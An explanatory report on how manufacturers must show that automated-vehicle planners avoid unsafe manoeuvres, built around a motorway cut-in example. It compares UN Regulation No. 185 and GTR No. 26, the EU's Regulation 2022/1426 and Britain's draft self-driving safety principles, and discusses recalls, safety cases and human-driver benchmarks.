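# Showing that automated vehicles avoid unsafe manoeuvres: rules, standards, formal specifications and simulation

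## What a planner decides, and what it means to show that it is safe

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive a vehicle, within stated conditions, with no human driving. Robotaxis use an ADS, and so do cars that let the person behind the wheel look away on a motorway and take over again in other situations. Those cars have the lowest level of automation that the new UN rules cover, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules do not cover ordinary aids such as adaptive cruise control.

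The planner is the part of the ADS that uses sensor data to choose the vehicle's manoeuvre, path and speed, but not its destination. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for these systems, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of waypoints from the driving task. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, signalling, and "manoeuvre planning". A manufacturer that wants to sell such a vehicle has to show that the planning is safe, and no single test would be enough to show this.

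### From sensor data to motion

The classical design, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), is a chain of four steps. Perception uses raw sensor data to detect and classify objects, identify drivable areas, and estimate each road user's position and speed. Prediction forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning uses the forecast to generate a trajectory, which is a path and the speed along it. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The chain repeats many times a second with new data.

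EU law does not define a planner. The nearest equivalent is the "tactical function" in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the 2022 rules in March. This function includes deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, deciding when to start, and choosing the proper speed. It also includes perceiving the surroundings and executing the manoeuvre, so it spans three or four boxes in the engineer's diagram. Immediate actions to avoid a crash fall under a separate "operational function", so a lawyer and an engineer may well classify the same hard braking differently.

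The four-step chain lets engineers debug or replace one module without changing the rest. Its weak points are the connections between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may be optimised for detection scores that have little to do with driving well, that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use, and that the planner may be working from delayed or simplified information.

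End-to-end systems, which learn the whole process from sensor data to driving as one model, are a response to this. In the earliest versions, a neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands, with no recognisable intermediate stages. Most current designs are less radical. UniAD, an influential research system, still has stages for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but training adjusts all of them to serve the final plan. Guan and colleagues say such systems are end-to-end because their structure is learned around the driving, not because they lack structure. These systems therefore still contain something that plans, but an outsider may no longer find a clear interface for reading exactly what the planner received or giving it different input, which complicates assurance.

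### Unsafe with nothing broken

A car can pull out into a gap that is too small even when its brakes work, its sensors are clean and its software runs exactly as programmed. The EU rules distinguish such errors of judgement from failures of parts, with which car engineers have long experience. They use "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any system fault, such as an object that perception misses, fog or low sun, or a foreseeable mistake by another road user.

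A planner that accepts too small a gap because its designers set the minimum too low belongs under operational safety. The European Commission counts any unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent" as malfunctioning, so the same manoeuvre is a malfunction if a coding error causes it. The distinction is blurrier than the two names suggest, because the driver in the next lane would see no difference between the two cases.

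*SafePlanner* (2026) shows how such failures can arise in the planner of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, but the planner must first recognise what kind of scene the car is in. In one failure, a lane change did not succeed and the system looked for a new route. This erased the planning history, and the planner then judged the scene afresh, using a faulty condition for recognising a stop-sign scene. Other failures came from badly chosen parameter values, the algorithm that optimises the path, and functions that nobody had written yet. Engineers can correct a wrong parameter or branch with little risk of side effects, but changing the path optimiser may worsen results in scenarios that used to go well.

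Similar trouble has reached public roads. In a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Another company, Zoox, recalled 332 vehicles because they "crossed the lane line unnecessarily" at or near intersections, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* records. In both cases the defect is a piece of driving, and the remedy was new software. (The descriptions do not settle whether perception or planning was at fault, which is itself typical.)

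A software update does not always correct unsafe behaviour. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the regulator opened an investigation because Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Later in November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places with manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

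### A car cuts in

An automated car is driving along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Another car moves into its lane, leaving a 20 m gap between them, and stays at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The gap shrinks by 10 m every second, so the cars will collide in two seconds if neither changes speed or path.

The planner should brake, but it has to decide how hard. Braking too gently means hitting the car in front, while full braking at that speed risks a collision from behind. Steering into the next lane works only if that lane is free. Perhaps the planner should have acted earlier, when the other car began to drift towards the line. The EU rules require "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in, and "appropriate distances" from other road users. These requirements are sensible, but somebody must define "appropriate" in metres and seconds before a programmer can code it or an inspector can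 measure it.

It is also hard to say what counts as a failure. If the gap is 2 m instead of 20 m, the cars touch in a fifth of a second, before braking could make a difference, so a collision is weak evidence about the planner. A run may also end without a collision only because the other driver sped up. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's 2026 amendment requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users who cut in or cross. The rule can be this strict because those cars may not exceed 30 km/h. For driving in general, the 2022 rules require systems to avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions", which leaves room for argument about what was foreseeable.

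Engineers call the cut-in a scenario, meaning a described traffic situation whose details they can vary for testing. They can change the gap, the two speeds, the timing of the lane change and the grip of the road, and each combination is a new test. EU law sorts scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. A cut-in with a gap of 80 m would be nominal, one with a gap of 20 m may be critical, and one with a failed radar would be a failure scenario.

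How many of these combinations matter depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that the manufacturer chooses to design the ADS for. A wider ODD means there is more to prove. A robotaxi that never leaves city streets will not meet another car at 108 km/h, so nobody has to show what it would do in that case. A car whose ODD includes motorways in the rain has to handle the same cut-in on a wet road, where braking distances are longer and sensor data is poorer.

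Most of the difficulty is in showing that the planner responds safely every time, not just once. One good response to one cut-in shows only that the planner can handle that gap, at those speeds, on that surface, with that version of the software. A manufacturer also needs evidence about the other cut-ins its cars will encounter, most of which nobody will have tested.

### Why regulators judge the whole system

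In the EU, vehicles need type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle type before its maker may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal standards and the regulator intervenes later if a problem emerges.

Planners do not get a separate approval under either arrangement. EU approval covers a vehicle with regard to its whole ADS, and the application form gives "planning" as one example of what to describe under basic performance. The UN's global rules, which its vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, follow the same pattern. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the subjects the draft covered, none of which is a component: the driving task, interaction with the user, the manufacturer's safety management, the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring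 after deployment.

There are decent reasons for this. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls safety an emergent property, one that comes from the parts working together in a particular environment. A cautious planner is dangerous if perception keeps missing motorcycles, and a mediocre one may be acceptable at walking pace in a fenced yard. The benchmark is also a whole vehicle, since the EU rules define "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Finally, the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes the UN approach as "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A rule about planners would not be neutral, because it would assume that every ADS uses the four-step chain with a separate planner.

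The manufacturer instead presents a safety case. BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. A safety case contains a claim about what is supposed to be true, evidence (a test result, an analysis or a record), and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. People tend to leave out the argument, but *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) insists on it because test reports alone do not show how they are relevant to the claim.

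For the cut-in, part of a safety case might run like this. The main claim is that, within its ODD, the car poses no unreasonable risk when others cut in. Three smaller claims hold it up:

- Perception reports the other car's position and speed within a stated error and a stated delay.
- Given reports of that quality, the planner chooses a response that avoids a collision wherever a competent and careful human driver could.
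- The brakes and steering carry out the response as planned.

Evidence about the planner bears on the middle claim, which is conditional. Suppose a developer runs a million simulated cut-ins, gives the planner the exact position of the other car each time, and finds no avoidable collision. That would be a strong result about the planner, but it would not show that the car avoids such collisions. If the real perception system detects the cut-in half a second late, 5 of the 20 m are gone, and the planner has to solve a harder problem than the one in the simulation. To extend the result to the whole vehicle, the manufacturer also needs to establish the other two claims and show that the stated error and delay match what the simulation assumed.

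Evidence about the vehicle has the opposite weakness. If the complete car brakes in time on a test track, then perception, planner and brakes were together good enough on that occasion. The test does not show how close any of them came to failing, or whether a lucky early detection made up for a slow decision. Each trial also costs far more, so there will be fewer of them. A sound safety case needs both kinds of evidence and an argument that connects them.

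### What could serve as evidence

A popular and easy test gives the planner a situation from recorded human driving and measures how far its planned path lies from the one the human took. Guan and colleagues consider this weak evidence of safety, with good reason. Because the distance is a kind of average, a plan in the cut-in that lies within a metre or two of the human's may still hit the back of the other car. A plan that changes lanes safely scores badly if the human braked instead. The recorded car also never follows the planner's path, so the test cannot show whether the planner recovers from its own mistakes.

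Five other kinds of evidence are stronger. One is a formal definition of unsafe driving, a rule exact enough for a computer to check, which would replace "appropriate distance" with a number for every combination of speeds. A developer can then have a program search a simulator for cut-ins in which the planner breaks the rule. Finding one proves that the problem exists, at least in the simulator. If the search finds none, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on which cut-ins the program tried. Neither result shows how often the bad cases occur in traffic, so the manufacturer also needs a risk estimate, which weights each case by how likely it is. Track tests put the physical car in front of a real obstacle and check, among other things, whether the simulator was accurate. The record from public roads is the only evidence that includes situations nobody thought of, but it can't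 be collected until the cars are already encountering them.

The UN rules call for most of this mixture. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. They must also keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. The rules largely leave it to the safety case to establish how much each kind of evidence should count. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to persuade an assessor that its way of testing cut-ins was good enough,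 as well as pass the cut-in test.

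## What the UN and European rules require a manufacturer to show

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 (document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139). Their technical content is largely the same, but there are two because the forum serves two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Regulation No. 185 sets the terms for such an approval. The 1998 agreement also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It produces global technical regulations, which each country turns into national law in its own way.

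### Legal force in December 2026

Neither text yet allows anyone to sell a driverless car. Regulation No. 185 is formally still a draft. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force the same day, around the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object, and other countries can give notice that they will start applying it later. UN News reported in June that the rules would probably be in force in about a month, which was wrong for No. 185.

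The forum's vote established the global technical regulation, which takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should now begin the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, and should explain in writing if it finds it cannot. Countries may also keep their own stricter rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

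### What the vehicle has to do

The UN texts divide driving into nominal, critical and failure situations, much as EU law divides scenarios. They contain few numbers, and according to Sidley, the draft that the forum's working party approved in January 2026 had only general performance requirements and no quantitative ones. The ADS must detect and respond to the objects and events that matter for the driving task. Its driving behaviour must not cause a collision, and it must aim to make any unavoidable collision less severe.

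The rule is narrower than a duty to avoid every crash, because it covers only those the planner causes, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Hardly anyone would say that the planner caused a crash with a car that cut in 2 m ahead and left no time to brake. If the gap is 20 m and the planner does nothing for two seconds, the planner and the other driver have both contributed, and somebody has to decide whether the planner's share amounts to causing the collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, noted in its comments to NHTSA that a footnote in the draft acknowledged that causation is complex.

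The ADS must also comply with the traffic rules of the place where it drives. A planner cannot always apply these rules mechanically. For example, if a lorry is unloading in the car's lane and the line beside it is solid, whether the car may cross that line depends on local law and sometimes on a judgement about what is reasonable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports compliance as a design objective but argues that traffic laws often require discretion. It also considers it impracticable to have a separate version of the software for every jurisdiction.

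The list of things a planner must respond to is not settled. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that an annex to the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They postponed the question to a later meeting.

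Failure situations add a different kind of manoeuvre. If the ADS can no longer drive normally, it has to bring the vehicle into a "mitigated risk condition", typically a stop in a place that is as safe as circumstances allow. A British discussion paper, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, names several reasons for doing so:

- a collision or a fault;
- a remote command that ends automated driving;
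- departure from the ODD;
- a handover in which the user fails to take over.

The paper also lists open questions about how to define the condition and what the ADS must do afterwards. These are relevant to the planner because stopping is itself a manoeuvre, and a car that responds to its own fault by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a hazard for everybody behind it.

### How the manufacturer proves it

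Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must demonstrate safety in five steps. The first is to run a safety management system, meaning processes for managing safety from development until after deployment, with periodic internal and external audits. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of proposed guidance on the rules, an authority would check, among other things, that the safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of this work, describes the organisation and shows evidence of commitment. The policy should also explain how the company engages its staff in a culture of safety.

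The audit is relevant to a cut-in because somebody at the company chose the smallest gap the planner accepts. Somebody else should have reviewed that choice, and a third person should notice if data from the road suggests that the gap is too small. An audit can establish that these people exist, are qualified and talk to each other, but not that the gap is right. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues more generally that rules about processes do not create a minimum level of safety performance. That is true, but the audit is only one step, and a company with poor processes is unlikely to maintain a good planner through years of updates.

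The rules require "multi-pillar" validation, a mix of simulation, track tests and road trials. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible enough to rely on. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a late amendment to the global text in June proposed that the manufacturer should also document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together produce a simulated result).

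The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the simulation rules are too detailed, even covering the qualifications of individual staff, but don't define how much validation is sufficient. The second complaint is more serious. The draft required manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance found no guidance in it on how many scenarios would be enough or how to quantify foreseeability, and warned of an infinite test space. Even for one type of scenario, a cut-in by one other car, a tester has 100,000 combinations to run if the gap, the two speeds, the timing and the grip of the road each take ten values.

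The third step is the safety case, which brings the results together. It begins by describing the system and its ODD, including geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. It then sets out the safety concept and the claims, arguments and evidence, which must show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. An independent reviewer must also examine the case. The Alliance pointed out that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need.

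The Alliance also objects that the draft mixes up proof that the vehicle is safe with proof that it complies with each requirement. The two do differ. For example, a planner might brake so hard at every cut-in that other drivers keep running into the back of the car. The manufacturer might be able to argue that the car caused none of those collisions, but the risk could still be unreasonable. Manufacturers would benefit from keeping the two arguments separate, whatever the format of the document.

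In the fourth step, the authority audits the safety management system, assesses the test environments and the safety case, and can run confirmatory tests on a track or a public road. The draft global text made these tests optional for each country. A confirmatory test can reveal that a manufacturer's simulated car brakes better than the real one. But a handful of runs can only sample the 100,000 cut-ins, so the authority depends heavily on its assessment of the safety case. The Alliance says no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth, but it has an interest in saying so because it would prefer no review before deployment in the United States.

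Although the UK welcomed the rules, it too has criticised them. In a paper of 30 September 2026, it compared the requirements in Regulation No. 185 with the section on how authorities assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the assessment section omits some requirements and contains provisions that correspond to none. The UK asked whether the forum should align the section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Until the forum decides, two authorities could check different things and both believe they have followed the regulation.

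Another British paper discusses approving an ADS as a separate unit, which a supplier could then sell to several vehicle makers. That could avoid repeated assessments of the same system. But the requirements are hard to split between the supplier and the vehicle maker because, for example, the planner's braking distance depends on the vehicle's brakes. The supplier may also withhold information, and it may be unclear who is legally responsible.

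In the last step, which has no end date, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles in use, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report to the authority and apply what it learns to its hazard analysis. The draft included both occurrence reports and periodic reports, and it separated "critical" from "significant" occurrences. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder for automated driving, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

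The reporting criteria are still disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", so broad that it might cover buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objects to counting every crash after which a vehicle needs towing, because minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated car. These objections are fair if the aim is to measure the severity of injuries or repairs, but weaker if it is to assess the planner, since a slight bump can reveal the same bad decision as a serious crash.

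The people drafting the guidance have also argued about collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a proposal to remove them from the list of failures to meet the driving requirements, because a collision in itself breaks no requirement and manufacturers must report it as a critical occurrence anyway. The first reason follows from the wording of the rule, which prohibits causing a collision but not being involved in one.

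According to GlobalAutoRegs, a further proposal on reports of unreasonable risk would have manufacturers report deviations or limitations that impair driving within the ODD and come from events that are unsafe or beyond the expected variation. A pattern of late braking at cut-ins could then be reportable before anybody is hurt. But the proposal would also delete a reference to reduced safety margins, which seems a pity, because a planner that has started to leave smaller gaps is the kind of early warning that monitoring ought to pick up.

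Researchers have started looking for measurements that could provide such warnings. In October the European Commission presented work on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs gives the results as scores on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path, scored 0.832. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. That makes it useful for comparing fleets or software versions, but if it were used as an alarm, most of its alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

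### Measuring a competent and careful driver

Under the general standard behind all these steps, the ADS must pose no unreasonable risk and must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The phrase describes an attentive person who knows how to drive, which excludes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. It does not specify a reaction time, braking force or following distance.

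The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers the main defect to be that the standard neither defines the baseline nor specifies how a manufacturer would show that its system matches it. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards do not yet exist, and warns that codifying the comparison too early could create more ambiguity than it resolves.

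The cut-in shows why the choice of reference driver matters. The gap is 20 m, the automated car is closing at 10 m/s, and the other car holds its speed. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² uses 8.3 m of the gap to lose the excess speed (10² divided by 2 × 6). That leaves 11.7 m, or 1.17 seconds, to notice the other car and react. A driver who reacts in 1.0 second avoids the collision with 1.7 m to spare. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the other car while still going about 6 m/s faster. Both might count as competent and careful, so a planner that crashes here would fail against the first driver but meet the standard if the manufacturer chose the second.

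The Alliance makes a similar complaint about the rule against causing collisions, which it calls absolute and unachievable. It argues that no driving system can overcome hidden objects, unpredictable road users or the physics of stopping. But in many of those cases the ADS would not have caused the collision, so it would not have broken the rule. The objection remains valid in that a repeatable test needs a repeatable way to decide who caused a crash, and the draft did not contain one. The Alliance would instead rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, but that is no easier to measure without a numerical limit. Despite its objections, the Alliance supported adopting the global text.

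The drafters respond in a guidance and interpretation document, which gives explanations and examples alongside the text of the rules. On 31 May the UK proposed wording that would allow more than one way of applying the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One way is to compare the ADS with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a human in the same scenario. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already contains such a model. The other way is to describe how a competent and careful driver behaves and show that the ADS behaves that way. For the cut-in, the description might include easing off when a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, then restoring a proper distance without braking harshly.

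In a fuller version of the wording, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the competent and careful driver is a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. The manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, and take account of national differences. It may combine approaches, none of which is presumed to be better than the others. If it uses data about a population of drivers, it needs to select, process and interpret the data appropriately.

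This partly answers the objection, because a manufacturer now has an idea of what kind of argument an authority would accept. It still has no threshold, so it has to choose between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds and defend that choice, and another manufacturer may defend a different one before a different authority. Comparison with a reference driver gives a clear result, but only in scenarios for which someone has built a believable model. Descriptions of behaviour cover many more situations, but they tend to bring back words like "proper" and "harshly", which were the original problem.

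Regulators could write the numbers into law. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), engineers and a lawyer in Germany who studied how concrete such rules should be, mention metrics and checklists as one option. They want developers to have enough legal certainty without overregulation that would put them at a disadvantage against other markets. Fixed numbers have a further drawback for a planner. A developer will tune the system to pass at the stated gap and speed, and a good result there is little evidence of how the system performs at a slightly different gap.

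The guidance is not yet final. A draft of May 2026 was meant to support implementation without adding obligations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), so a manufacturer could depart from it and still comply. Some countries wanted to finish it early, while others feared that a changed timetable would disrupt their consultations. In September the working party decided to send a revised version to the forum as an informal document for November, with possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). It filed that version on 13 November (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the schedule holds, Regulation No. 185 will enter into force about two months before the forum can adopt the guidance.

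The rules will change too. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments in a second phase, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has asked the group to take up end-to-end systems, among other subjects.

### The EU's own regulation

The EU did not wait for the UN. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has been in force since 2022, and the consolidated version of 24 March 2026 includes that month's amendment. The regulation is for fully automated vehicles, so it leaves out cars whose user must be ready to take over. In its original form it covered three uses, as the European Commission listed them:

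- vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area;
- "hub-to-hub" vehicles on a predefined route with fixed start and end points;
- automated valet parking in predefined facilities.

Annex II contains the performance requirements. In the European Commission's 2022 text, several of its headings concern the planner directly: critical traffic scenarios, the boundaries of the ODD, failure scenarios, and the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The 2022 text also includes the duties on distances, anticipation and foreseeable collisions discussed with the cut-in. If every available manoeuvre endangers somebody's life, the ADS may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, so a planner that values a child's life above a pensioner's would be unlawful.

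The vehicle must recognise when it reaches the edge of its ODD and stop safely if it can't continue. A shuttle that may not drive in heavy rain therefore needs a plan for when heavy rain begins, and the manufacturer needs evidence that the plan works in heavy rain, even though the shuttle isn't designed for ordinary driving in it.

Annex III describes how the authority assesses all this, and is more concrete than the UN texts about where scenarios come from. The manufacturer starts by listing the roads and conditions in the ODD. It then works out which objects and events the vehicle could meet there, and what the vehicle must be able to do about each. On a motorway, for example, another car may change lanes, so the vehicle must be able to respond to a cut-in. This analysis produces the nominal scenarios, to which critical and failure scenarios are added.

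At that stage the cut-in is still a "logical" scenario, which gives ranges instead of single values, such as a gap between 5 and 100 m. To run tests, the manufacturer has to turn it into concrete scenarios, each with one value for the gap, each vehicle's speed and every other parameter. The choice of those values largely determines how hard the test is. A manufacturer that spreads the gaps evenly across the range will run most of the tests at gaps that any planner can manage.

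The rest of the assessment resembles the UN's. According to the European Commission's preamble, the regulation sets criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. It also sets criteria for validation results, especially from simulation, requires a safety management system, and specifies what data from vehicles in use the manufacturer must report to the approval authority. Here, too, a separate document helps with interpretation. Its contributors include an independent consultant (European Commission, 2025).

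Unlike the UN rules, the EU rules offer a numerical criterion for acceptable risk. Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and to derive its validation targets from them. The manufacturer should consider accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A note in the 2022 text suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, with reference to accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

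A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to cover that many hours and, at exactly the indicative rate, would cause one death on average in that time. A manufacturer therefore cannot confirm the figure by test driving before approval and has to break it down by hazard. Suppose it allots 1% of the total to dangerous cut-ins and expects each vehicle to meet one every 100 hours (both values are illustrative). At most one such cut-in in ten million may then end in a death. This gives the planner a target, but the target is only as reliable as the estimate of how often dangerous cut-ins happen.

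| | UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | No. 185 open to objections until the end of January 2027; GTR No. 26 takes effect through national law | In force |
| Vehicles | Includes cars whose user must be ready to take over | Fully automated vehicles only |
| Collisions | The ADS must not cause them | The ADS must avoid reasonably foreseeable ones |
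| Human benchmark | Competent and careful driver | Manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
| Number for acceptable risk | None | Indicative 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour (2022 text) |
| After deployment | Monitoring, with occurrence and periodic reports | Reports of specified data to the approval authority |

The EU and UN human benchmarks differ more than their similar wording suggests. The EU defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving as it is, and the accident data for manual driving include deaths caused by drunk, tired and reckless drivers. An ADS could improve on that record and still drive worse than a competent and careful human driver, which is the UN's benchmark. The UN standard is more demanding in principle, but a manufacturer will find it easier to show that it has met the EU's, because accident statistics already exist, while a model of a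 competent and careful driver has to be constructed first.

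## What Britain, the United States and China require

Britain is adding a second test on top of type approval. In the United States, no federal official approves a planner before sale. China is writing its own standard, which is more detailed than the UN rules.

### Britain's self-driving test

A vehicle that meets the UN requirements will be able to get type approval in Britain, but it will need a separate authorisation before it may drive itself. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle only if it "satisfies the self-driving test". While an authorised feature is driving, the company behind it is legally responsible for how the car drives, instead of the person in the car.

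To pass the test, a vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to drive it autonomously, and it must be able to travel this way safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. The Act defines "safely" almost circularly, as travelling to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" as travelling with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

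The Act defines "legally" in terms of the probability of breaking traffic law. A vehicle can therefore meet the definition even if it occasionally crosses a solid line to pass an unloading lorry, which a flat duty to comply would rule out. The Act is stricter once a vehicle is on the road. A single infraction allows the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement, though the government is not obliged to do so.

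The test also depends on where the car will drive, so the same car might pass for motorways and fail for city centres. The authorisation must list the locations and circumstances for which the car passed. This list resembles an ODD, except that the government makes the final decision on it instead of the manufacturer.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the test. The government can demand information from this company, which commits an offence if it withholds the information or gives false answers. These offences matter because most of the evidence about a planner will come from the company that built it or sells it.

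The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which also handles type approval, will decide on authorisations, according to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. It cannot authorise anything yet, because the Act first requires a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The government plans to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood's ministerial announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

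### The ten draft principles

The draft statement appeared in June 2026 in a consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions;
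5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive autonomously only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Much of this resembles the advice given to learner drivers. When a car cuts in, the third principle calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" and the fourth for "safe margins". Like EU law, they leave the distances and times unspecified. The fifth principle does rule out a planner that keeps wide margins by braking hard at every sign of a possible cut-in, because the drivers behind could not predict its behaviour.

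Under the sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A manufacturer therefore could not cite an overall reduction in harm to defend a planner that saved many car occupants but put cyclists at greater risk.

Under the tenth, a manufacturer that compares its system with human drivers should use data that come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the rules. The draft UN guidance leaves the choice of driver data largely to the manufacturer, so the British text would leave less room for argument about what counts as a competent and careful driver.

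The department left out explainability, which it considers better dealt with elsewhere in the framework. The ten principles would therefore not require a company to explain why its planner chose a particular manoeuvre, which may be the hardest thing to explain about an end-to-end system.

### Behaviours instead of a number

Some participants in the government's research wanted a numerical standard, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport decided against this, mainly because of the amount of evidence it would require. No company operates self-driving vehicles at scale in Great Britain, and the department expects the pilots to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.

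Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers average one injury collision per million miles and that a pilot has 20 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year. Over those 600,000 miles, human drivers would average 0.6 such collisions. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 55% chance of finishing the year without one, so a clean record would prove very little.

The benchmark is also uncertain. Risk varies between types of road, official statistics may miss some collisions, and some police forces have had trouble with their data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Finally, collision figures arrive too late, because the Secretary of State must decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a record.

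These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of entry, but weaker reasons to have no numerical benchmark at all. The Act requires the government to assess every year how the authorised vehicles are performing, and to frame its principles so that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and make the roads safer. The government will find it hard to report on that without comparing collision rates, so it will eventually need a benchmark. If it published one early, manufacturers would know what data to collect.

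The department prefers behaviours partly because people describe good driving that way. Participants in workshops it commissioned readily listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, but seldom mentioned statistics. An assessor can also look for these behaviours before a vehicle goes on sale. The department reasons that if automated vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will become safer.

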